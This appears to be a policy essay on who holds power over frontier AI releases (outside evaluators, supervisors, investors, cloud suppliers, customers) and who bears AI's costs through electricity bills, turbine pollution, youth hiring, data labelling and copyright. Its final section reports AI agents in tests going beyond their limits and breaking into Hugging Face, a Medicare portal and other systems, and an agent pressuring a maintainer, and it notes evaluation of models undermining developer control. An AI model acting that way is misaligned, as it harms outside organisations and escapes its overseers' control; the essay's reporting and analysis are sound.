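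METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been a year before. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

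Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is good if others really could use the details that way. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing the details, so they have to trust METR's account of what is missing.

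METR could disagree with Anthropic publicly, but it had no right to make the company act on that disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People exposed to the risk benefit from knowing about such a disagreement.

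OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

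Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

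Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms it agreed to for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce judges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

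Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on talking to staff and pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

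That is hard to dispute on the published terms. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to what the two chief executives promised, but both companies choose their own evaluators.

### Evaluator or supervisor

Even an evaluator who could read every message would have no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such an evaluator is an auditor, and that the companies need a supervisor like those that oversee banks. They name three things a bank supervisor has that Anthropic's September plan left out.

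The paper proposes paying supervisors from a shared fund, managed by an independent body, to which all participating developers would contribute. If a developer paid its supervisors directly, it could stop paying them when they criticized it. The paper also proposes an escalation path in which a supervisor's concern would go to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

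The last is a power to halt specific actions. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that it cover starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). Whoever holds this power would not report to the chief executive, so the developer could not dismiss them.

Some elements of outside decision rights already exist. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. An outside evaluator can therefore bring evidence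 directly to people who can act on it, which is an improvement on only publishing a report. But the committee can ignore the evidence, and it answers to OpenAI's own foundation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could create the first supervisors before any law requires them. They cite the clearing house that New York's banks ran before the United States had a central bank. It examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. But a developer that could lose years of work to a stop may withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the stops on training and release to take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, and they expect that lasting oversight will need a law.

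Opponents of an outside veto can reply that the outsider may know too little to use it well. METR's work at Anthropic supports this worry, because after weeks of privileged access, researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. If METR had held a veto, it is unclear whether a "plausible" crossing of an early-warning threshold would have been enough to justify using it, since METR itself thought the catastrophic risk was low. Stopping work on that basis might often be a mistake, but an outsider who waited for certainty could act too late.

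The people who know enough to supervise frontier developers may also be too close to the industry. Many of those who can read a frontier developer's training records have worked for one or hope to, and they depend on the developer to show them the right records. Even without corruption, a supervisor can become reluctant to use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

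Giving a veto to someone who answers to nobody would also replace one unchecked power with another. If a supervisor wrongly held up an update that would have fixed the hospital chatbot's missed cases, patients with chest pain would suffer from the mistake. They would be as unable to remove the supervisor as they are to remove the developer's chief executive.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor's emergency stop should be short, that only an independent body could extend it, and that the developer should have a fast right of appeal. The supervisor would also record its decisions not to act, for review by others. These rules limit the damage from a bad stop, but they leave open who appoints the independent body. Unless an elected government or the people exposed to the risks have some part in the appointment, those people would be better protected but still have no control.

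A veto is easiest to justify when a mistake can't be undone and waiting does little harm, as with a two-week delay before a developer publishes a model's weights. It is much harder to justify for routine updates, which the developer can reverse within hours and which may fix a safety problem.

### Investors and suppliers

Investors can ask questions before they put money in, refuse to provide more, and vote for directors where their shares allow it. They seldom have a formal right to stop a release, but they can still influence a developer's decisions. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI but had no seat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. It offered to hire him and any staff who followed, which made the employees' threat to leave credible and helped to reverse the board's decision.

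Microsoft used its influence to protect a company it depended on. Large pension funds and asset managers have a different reason to get involved: they own shares in nearly every big company, including those that a release might harm. In the earlier example, a developer expects to gain $30 million from a release that has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, because it would pay only $200 million of that damage. Suppose another $600 million would fall on other companies, and a pension fund owns 5% of the developer and of each of those companies. The fund's share of the developer's gain is $1.5 million, but its expected loss on the other companies is 5% × 10% × $600 million, or $3 million, so it would be better off without the release.

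This gives such funds a financial reason to represent some outsiders' interests. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the funds to ask developers who can stop a release, publish which developers answer, and vote accordingly. But the remaining $200 million of damage falls on households and doesn't appear in the fund's accounts either.

Cloud companies and chipmakers have more direct power, since a frontier model can't run without their equipment. A cloud company can cut a customer off quickly if the contract allows it. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month. A chipmaker can refuse the next order but usually can't switch off chips it has already delivered. Governments can also limit who gets this equipment, as the United States does when it restricts exports of advanced chips.

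Suppliers have strong reasons not to use this power against a frontier developer. Parler was a small customer, whereas Anthropic made agreements for computing worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and sell its models, so cutting it off would hurt their own businesses. The paper proposes that suppliers make outside supervision a condition of providing computing. This would be powerful if suppliers adopted it, but the first to do so might lose the contract to another.

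### Customers and users

The contract between a developer and a deployer divides control over how people use a model. The developer's usage policy forbids certain uses, and the deployer decides what to do with the model within those limits. The developer usually keeps the right to change or retire the model, as in the hospital's contract.

A large customer can negotiate rights that the standard terms don't include. A chain of 40 hospitals might get 90 days' notice of each new model and the right to keep using the old one in the meantime, which would give its doctors time to test the new version on real messages about chest pain. The chain could delay the update, but only for its own patients. This wouldn't help a small clinic on standard terms, even though its patients face the same danger.

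Government departments are among the largest customers, and legislatures control their budgets. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures should require military and intelligence agencies to keep a record of their decisions to deploy frontier systems, with the contents classified if necessary. A government that buys a model can therefore have a say over how it is used, even if that government has no law covering the developer.

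A usage policy protects outsiders only if the supplier finds out that a customer has broken it. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The following month the company cut the unit off from some cloud storage and AI services, and its president, Brad Smith, credited the newspaper's reporting. Microsoft already had the right to stop the use, but it did not look at its customers' data and so depended on journalists to find out about it. The people whose calls the unit recorded were not parties to the contract and could not have enforced it.

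Individual users can complain, cancel or sue, and sometimes they achieve more by protesting together. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked, from ChatGPT. Users objected loudly, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users won a delay of about six months because they noticed the change at once and many of them paid for the service.

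The table shows what each party can do about a frontier developer's release. It leaves out powers that exist only as proposals.

| Party | Can ask | Can delay | Can stop | Can punish afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, and can evaluate the model | Yes, within the EU | Yes, within the EU; no known use yet | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| US federal government | Yes | Yes | Yes, as in June 2026 | Yes, through agencies and courts |
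| California and New York | Yes: safety frameworks and incident reports (New York from 2027) | Only through a court | Only through a court | Lawsuits and penalties |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, within the agreed access | No | No | Can publish criticism, subject to redactions |
| Investors | Yes | By withholding new money | Rarely, by replacing directors | Can sell shares or sue |
| Cloud companies | Yes, before signing | By holding back capacity | Yes, if the contract allows it; costly for both sides | Can end the contract |
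| Chipmakers | Yes, before selling | By refusing new orders | No, once they have delivered the chips | Can refuse later orders |
| Deployers and large customers | Yes, before signing | Their own switch to a new model, if the contract allows it | Their own use only | Can leave or sue |
| Individual users | Yes, but may get no answer | Occasionally, by protesting together | Their own use only | Can cancel, complain or sue |
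| Bystanders | Yes, but may get no answer | No | No | Can sue, if they can trace the harm |

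## Tracing everyday costs to the people who pay them

A model can work as intended and still leave people poorer, sicker or out of work. These harms can be harder to trace than a missed heart attack because they reach people through electricity bills, air pollution, or jobs that employers never advertise.

### From the first bill to the last payer

To work out who ultimately bears a cost (its incidence), an analyst identifies the cost, finds who pays it first, traces how that party passes it on, subtracts any compensation, and compares the result with what would have happened otherwise.

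Suppose a new data centre needs $120 million of power lines and substations. The utility borrows the money and recovers it through its customers' bills. If the regulator divides the cost in proportion to electricity sales, households pay 60%, other firms 15% and the data centre 25%. Ignoring interest, one million households then pay $72 million, or an average of $72 each. A family that heats its home with electricity and uses three times the average would pay $216.

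The other firms owe $18 million. A bakery among them can raise the price of bread to cover its share, so households pay some of the $18 million too. The data centre can recover part of its $30 million by charging an AI company more for computing, and the AI company can raise its subscription price.

If the data centre's owner pays for a $5 rebate to every household, this step subtracts $5 from each household's cost. Compensation is the only form of redress to subtract here. Halting or correcting a harm already reduces the original cost, so subtracting it here would count it twice.

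The last step is to compare households' bills with what they would have been without the data centre. Perhaps $20 million of the work replaces worn-out lines that the utility would have replaced anyway. Without the data centre, households would have bought 80% of the electricity (60 units out of 75) and paid $16 each for that work. The data centre also pays $40 million of the cost of older lines, which everyone else would otherwise have paid, and households get 80% of that saving.

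| Step | Change per household | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the upgrade | +$72 | $72 |
| Rebate from the data centre's owner | −$5 | $67 |
| Work the utility would have done anyway | −$16 | $51 |
| Data centre's payments towards older lines | −$32 | $19 |

If the data centre covered $70 million of the older costs instead of $40 million, households would save $56 on those costs and end up $5 better off overall. The same upgrade can therefore raise or lower bills, depending on how much of the older costs the data centre covers.

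The regulator could also make the data centre pay all $120 million, because it caused the need for the upgrade. How much of that the owner passes on depends on competition. If the AI company can easily rent computing elsewhere, it will refuse to pay more, and the owner's shareholders will lose the money. If the owner passes on $48 million and the AI company has four million subscribers, each could pay up to $12, though they at least chose to buy a service that uses the lines.

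Suppose that under the first rule the data centre's owner, the AI company and the subscribers gain a total of $100 million from the project, while households lose $19 million. The net gain is $81 million. The project counts as an improvement under a test that economists trace to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead. But the test doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation, so the analyst should write down each group's gain or loss before adding them up.

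### Electricity bills

PJM, the grid operator for 13 US states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available in a future year. Electricity suppliers pay this charge first and recover it from their customers. The price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 in the auction for 2024/25 to $269.92 in the next, and was $325 in the latest, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Temporary caps kept prices from going higher in the last three auctions.

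PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the charges in the July 2026 auction to data centres (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). It also attributes to them nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Phillips gives reasons to treat these figures with caution in the newsletter article *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. The July figure was preliminary, and the monitor's head, Joseph Bowring, has argued for a separate auction for data centres. PJM also points out that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some buyers have protected themselves against the auction price.

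Part of this cost has already reached the wholesale market. In the first half of 2026, data-centre demand in the capacity auctions raised the cost of wholesale power from $103.40 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). If suppliers passed on all of this increase, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month. Wholesale power cost $38 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier, so data-centre demand in the capacity auctions can explain less than a third of the rise. Fuel prices and congested power lines also contributed. The monitor's estimate excludes any effect data centres had on energy and transmission prices.

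Customers pay these charges even when the data centres are in another state. "Hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland," says David Lapp, whose office represents the state's electricity customers. According to Phillips, the office has complained to the federal regulator that PJM's rules also make Marylanders pay $2 billion of the capital cost of transmission lines for data centres. Lapp's job is to argue for lower bills, and the regulator may disagree with him.

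PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so customers can pay for capacity meant for data centres that are never built. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removes data centres from the forecast. They warn of billions in unnecessary costs.

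#### Wholesale prices in Texas

New power lines were the whole cost in the invented example, but in Texas they may be the smaller part. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced data-centre projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. It links the construction of power plants and lines to wholesale prices, and wholesale prices to what households pay between May and October.

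Under 2023 weather conditions, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $25 a month for a home using 1,500 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices made up 68% of the increase and transmission charges 32%. Even if a regulator made data centres pay for every new transmission line, households would still pay about two-thirds of the increase.

Leaving data centres out of the group that shares transmission charges raised the figure to 1.87 cents, while allowing new gas plants beside the data centres cut it to 0.92 cents. These projections assume companies build everything they have announced. The result also ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model used.

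#### Evidence that rates fell

However, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. They attribute this to the effect in the last line of the table above, where a large new customer takes over part of the fixed cost of the grid.

Comparing states would not establish how data centres affect household electricity rates, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. This length helps predict where data centres were built, and they argue that it has no other connection with electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output. They estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household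 rates by about 0.4%. Highway length predicts data centres only weakly, but the result held up under a test designed for that weakness. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities.

I wouldn't extend the finding to 2026, and Watten and colleagues don't either. They caution that supply limits could reverse it, and their data stop before PJM's higher auction prices took effect in June 2025. Comparing states also misses costs that both states share. If data centres in Virginia raise the auction price equally for Virginia and Maryland, the gap between the two doesn't change, and the method finds no effect. Watten and colleagues did look for effects on neighbouring states, but that analysis was too weak to settle much.

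Other reviews are just as mixed. Wiser (2025), in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, concludes that the effect "could go either way". E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) mentions a working paper that found a small average price rise in some US counties after their first data centre arrived. It also notes that Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had some of the smallest rate increases. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on spare capacity. A new customer helps cover a grid's fixed costs when there is capacity to spare, but bids up the price for everyone when there isn't.

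#### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited them. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Applicants must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic.

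Regulators had little of this information. They had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about water and power, and 28 replied, as Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Two weeks after the order, the state expected to audit up to 300 projects, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

Texas's pause on connecting data centers to the grid protects electricity customers for a while, but it hurts others, including landowners who lose a sale and builders who have to wait. Some developers may give up. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes draft rules under which a developer that withdrew a large project would get back only 20% of its remaining deposit. The other 80% would go towards helping electricity customers. The state may soften that rule.

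Data centres that generate all their own power don't need the grid, so the order may not apply to them. That gives owners a reason to install gas turbines, which would spare electricity customers the cost but expose neighbours to the exhaust.

### Pollution that no bill records

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre runs on a fleet of gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide levels around the site with those in earlier years. Levels from April to July 2026 were about 50% higher. Relative to each place's usual variation, this was the largest increase among 656 US urban locations.

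About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Of these residents, 76% are Black and 27% are below the federal poverty line. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, which did not authorise the turbines. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor, so residents could not have learned of the increase from public readings.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet causes 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Only 18% of the deaths are in Mississippi. Another 35% are in Tennessee, and the rest are in states further away. Because individual deaths can't be traced to the turbines, the estimate comes from an inventory of their emissions and a model of how these gases turn into fine particles. A second model gave an estimate of 6 deaths, and using a newer study of how particles affect adults nearly doubled the first estimate to 8.5. None of these estimates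 includes childhood asthma or the effects of ozone.

Dollar values vary even more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* estimates that turbines at an AI data centre in Memphis, with emissions similar to Southaven's, could create a health burden of $160 million a year. That is more than three times the Southaven figure, so an analyst should report a range and say which model produced each estimate.

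Exhaust treatment would prevent most of the harm. Turbines without it produced about 78% of the fleet's electricity but 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Mississippi classifies the turbines as temporary and doesn't require them to have the treatment. Over one short stay, treatment costs more than the damage it prevents. Over 30 years on new turbines, it prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost, but only if the calculation includes deaths in every state. Mississippi's own share is less than one death a year. A state regulator who considered only Mississippi and only this year could reasonably conclude that treatment wasn't worth the money.

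*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that some 2,800 US data centres caused about $25 billion in pollution and climate damage in 2025, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Greenhouse gases account for about 80% of the damage, and most of the harm from these gases will fall on people in later decades. The estimate covers all kinds of data centres, including those that store photographs and run payroll software. TechBriefly (2026) puts AI's share at $3.7 billion.

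Muller also estimates that if AI raised US output by 0.5%, which is an assumption, this damage would equal 2.4% of the gain. Few public projects have estimated costs this low relative to their benefits. But the gain goes mostly to people who own, sell or use AI, and a Memphis resident with lung disease may get very little of it.

### Young people looking for a first job

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which a Stanford team updated in August. The update uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The team sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do, then tracked employment in each group by age.

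Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

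Employers mostly reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them, with little change in how many left. This makes the cost hard to see, because a graduate who never got an interview, unlike a worker who was sacked, has no record of losing a job and cannot know that an AI system was the reason. A graduate who would have earned $50,000 in customer service but earns $38,000 in a shop loses only the $12,000 difference each year, and her parents may bear some of that by paying her rent. The employer saves the full salary minus the cost of the AI, and its customers may see slightly lower prices.

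Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they account for exposure to interest rates and remote work, or leave out technology firms. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, which an explanation based on interest rates wouldn't predict.

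However, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and part of it predates ChatGPT. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI.

Several studies have found no clear effect of AI on workers as a whole. In 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of chatbot use in 11 Danish occupations to official records and found practically no effect on earnings or hours. That October, Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's launch. These results don't refute the Stanford finding, because an average over all workers can easily stay flat while people in their early twenties fare worse. A policy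 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research says that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. I think that the gap is real and that nobody yet knows how much of it AI explains.

### Data workers, authors and artists

No payroll company keeps comparable records of the people who label data for AI developers. Many are contractors in countries where the developer has no office, and confidentiality agreements often stop them from talking. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers were paid between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI was paying their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour.

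The wage is only the most visible cost of content moderation and data labelling. In 2025 the labour-rights group Equidem interviewed 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded dozens of cases of psychological harm. Such interviews can show that the harm happens but not how often, because people who have suffered may be more willing to talk. When a labeller develops insomnia or panic attacks, she bears the cost first, then her family and perhaps a public clinic. The price the developer pays per labelled item covers none of this cost unless the contract requires treatment or sick pay.

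Data workers also risk losing their jobs when a developer changes its methods. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 people who labelled data for its Grok models, because it wanted more specialists and fewer generalists.

Authors have a stronger position, because copyright gives them grounds to sue. In June 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books.

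Lawyers' fees come out of that $3,000 first. An author and a publisher typically divide the rest, so a novelist might receive less than $1,500. Anthropic had downloaded around seven million copies, many of them duplicates, but only books whose US copyright was registered in time qualified. Writers whose books were unregistered received nothing from the settlement, nor did illustrators or people whose blog posts ended up in training data.

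Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, and scanned them. An author earns nothing from a second-hand sale, so if Anthropic had bought every book second-hand, the novelist would have received $1,500 less. Compared with that outcome, the settlement overcompensated for the copying.

It did not compensate for competition from the finished model, which may cost writers and artists far more. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on the job site Upwork after ChatGPT appeared. In the occupations it affected most, such as copy-editing, freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Designers and illustrators had similar losses after image generators arrived. The study covers only the first months of models much weaker than today's, so it is poor evidence of the size of the loss now.

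Anthropic's investors probably paid most of the $1.5 billion. A company that could profitably charge more would already be doing so, and a one-off payment for past conduct doesn't change what customers will pay. But a licence fee on every future book would raise the cost of each new model for any developer that had to pay it, and the developer would probably pass some of that cost on to subscribers.

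### When a model disappears or never arrives

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users had to rewrite instructions that had worked well with it. Others had used it for company or comfort, and described losing it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers, so people on the free version had to pay at least $20 a month or go without it.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so that fraction could mean several hundred thousand people, all of whom a percentage-based cut-off would have left out.

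GPT-4o tended to flatter people and agree with them, and some families blamed it for encouraging relatives who were in crisis. Withdrawing the model may have protected users who were very attached to it, so their loss doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have kept it. An analyst can record both the loss and the protection for the same person, as well as the computing that OpenAI saved.

People rarely campaign for a model they have never used, so the harm from withholding one attracts less attention. Suppose the AI company has a new version of the hospital's chatbot that would catch 12 more urgent cases a year, and delays it for two months of tests. On average, two patients get treatment late because of the delay, and neither they nor the hospital will ever find out. Drug regulators have the same difficulty because patients harmed by an approved medicine can appear on television, while deaths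 caused by waiting for approval look like any other deaths from the disease.

This is a good argument for counting the harm caused by delay, but it gives little reason to skip the tests. If the tests have a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would have caused 50 late treatments, they prevent five late treatments on average, while the delay causes two.

Real cases are harder to quantify. OpenAI's customers waited nearly two months for GPT-6.2 Astra after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those who could use another good model in the meantime lost only the difference between that model and GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have saved an accountant five hours a week and her existing model saves four, she lost one hour a week. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody in June, customers who had built a product around either model lost more, because they had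 to find and test a replacement without warning.

Partial restrictions also burden some people. If Fable 5's safeguards pass a biologist's legitimate question about a virus to the weaker model, she may get a worse answer. If that slows her work on a vaccine, the people who need it will wait longer. She can apply for fuller access, but that takes time, and a researcher at a small university may find it harder to qualify than one at a drug company.

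### One decision's share of an industry's costs

Most of the figures above measure the effects of the whole industry, so an analyst who used them in the map of a single release would greatly overstate its costs. The 19% gap in young people's employment is an example. If one developer had not released one model, most employers would have used a rival's, and the number of graduates they hired would hardly have changed.

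The loss of GPT-4o is at the other extreme, because only OpenAI could supply that model and so the whole cost of its removal comes from OpenAI's decision. The turbines in Southaven are almost as clear a case, because pollution rose as the turbine fleet grew and Qiang and colleagues could find no other source that explained it. But that pollution comes from the decision to power the data centre with turbines, not from the release of the model that runs there.

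Electricity costs are harder to divide, because they don't rise in proportion to demand. Zhou and colleagues also ran their model with only part of the announced demand. The first quarter of it raised household costs by 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour through wholesale prices, the second added 0.04 cents, the third 0.05 and the last 0.36. A data centre counted in the last quarter therefore seems to raise costs seven times as much as an identical one counted in the third, purely because of the order in which they are counted.

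An analyst can assess a single decision by asking what would change if only that decision had gone the other way. A release that runs on computers the developer already owns may add little to anyone's electricity bill, particularly if the developer would otherwise have used them for something else. The decision to build the data centre adds much more and needs to be mapped separately.

Asking only this question would leave no one responsible. Households would barely notice if any one of the 371 projects in Texas disappeared, yet together the projects add 1.64 cents to every kilowatt-hour. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this error in 1984 with a thousand torturers who each turn a thousand switches, so that none of them makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. The map of a release should therefore list industry-wide costs in separate rows, alongside the developer's approximate share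 of the industry's computing. Those rows also need a different entry under decision rights, because a developer can restore an old model on its own, but only a regulator or a legislature can change how a million households share the cost of a power line.

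## Harm from failures and misuse, and who pays for it

The costs of failures and misuse are less predictable than the cost of a new power line, which somebody always has to pay. When a company decides to run or release a model, nobody knows whether anything will go wrong, whom it will harm or how much it will cost. If something does go wrong, the first to pay is often an organisation that did not know anyone was taking a risk with its systems.

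### Tests that reached other people's systems

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, found in July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement but didn't know whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had chosen to run an unreleased model without its standard safety filters in an internal test, and the agents had gone beyond the limits of that test.

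Hugging Face bore the first costs when it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. It also advised its users to change their access tokens. If 100,000 users spent five minutes each on that, they lost more than 8,000 hours in total, and nobody will bill OpenAI for that time.

Other companies' safeguards made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model with downloadable weights and ran it on its own computers. A smaller victim without that equipment might have been unable to analyse the attack. This is a drawback of the filters, but not a reason to remove them, because they also make crimes harder to commit.

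The agents also got into four accounts at four other outside services, according to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, an analysis by the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's own costs in the millions by early August.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had chosen to test the models, but another company supplied the test environment, so the two may share responsibility for the faulty set-up. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. An organisation can't seek redress for a break-in it hasn't noticed, so any claim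 may have depended on Anthropic's decision to review its records.

The Australian government website that OpenAI's agents hacked was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Taxpayers bear the cost of investigating such a breach unless OpenAI reimburses the government. The people whose records a portal like this handles can't switch to another Medicare, whereas Hugging Face's users can store their models elsewhere.

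Tests run by organisations other than AI developers can also harm outsiders. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, an agent pressured a maintainer of an open-source project, although such tests are meant to protect the public. Many maintainers are unpaid, so what they lose may be time or sleep, which is hard to get compensation for. A liability rule that applied only to developers would also fail to cover such a case.

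When someone misuses AI to commit a crime, the criminal makes the last decision before the harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. In principle the thief should compensate the victims, but they seldom find the thief, so what they can recover depends on whether anyone else involved owes them compensation.

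### Four kinds of redress

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm. Recourse halts it, repair corrects it and aims to restore the harmed party to its earlier position, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it occurs. The first three can't start until someone recognises the harm. The necessary parties must then agree to the remedy or be compelled to (consensus), and the remedy must be physically, technically and legally possible (achievability).

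Most of the remedy came from Hugging Face itself, which removed the agents and rebuilt its systems. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and gave Hugging Face access to its frontier models with fewer restrictions. That access does more to help Hugging Face defend against future attacks than to compensate it for this one.

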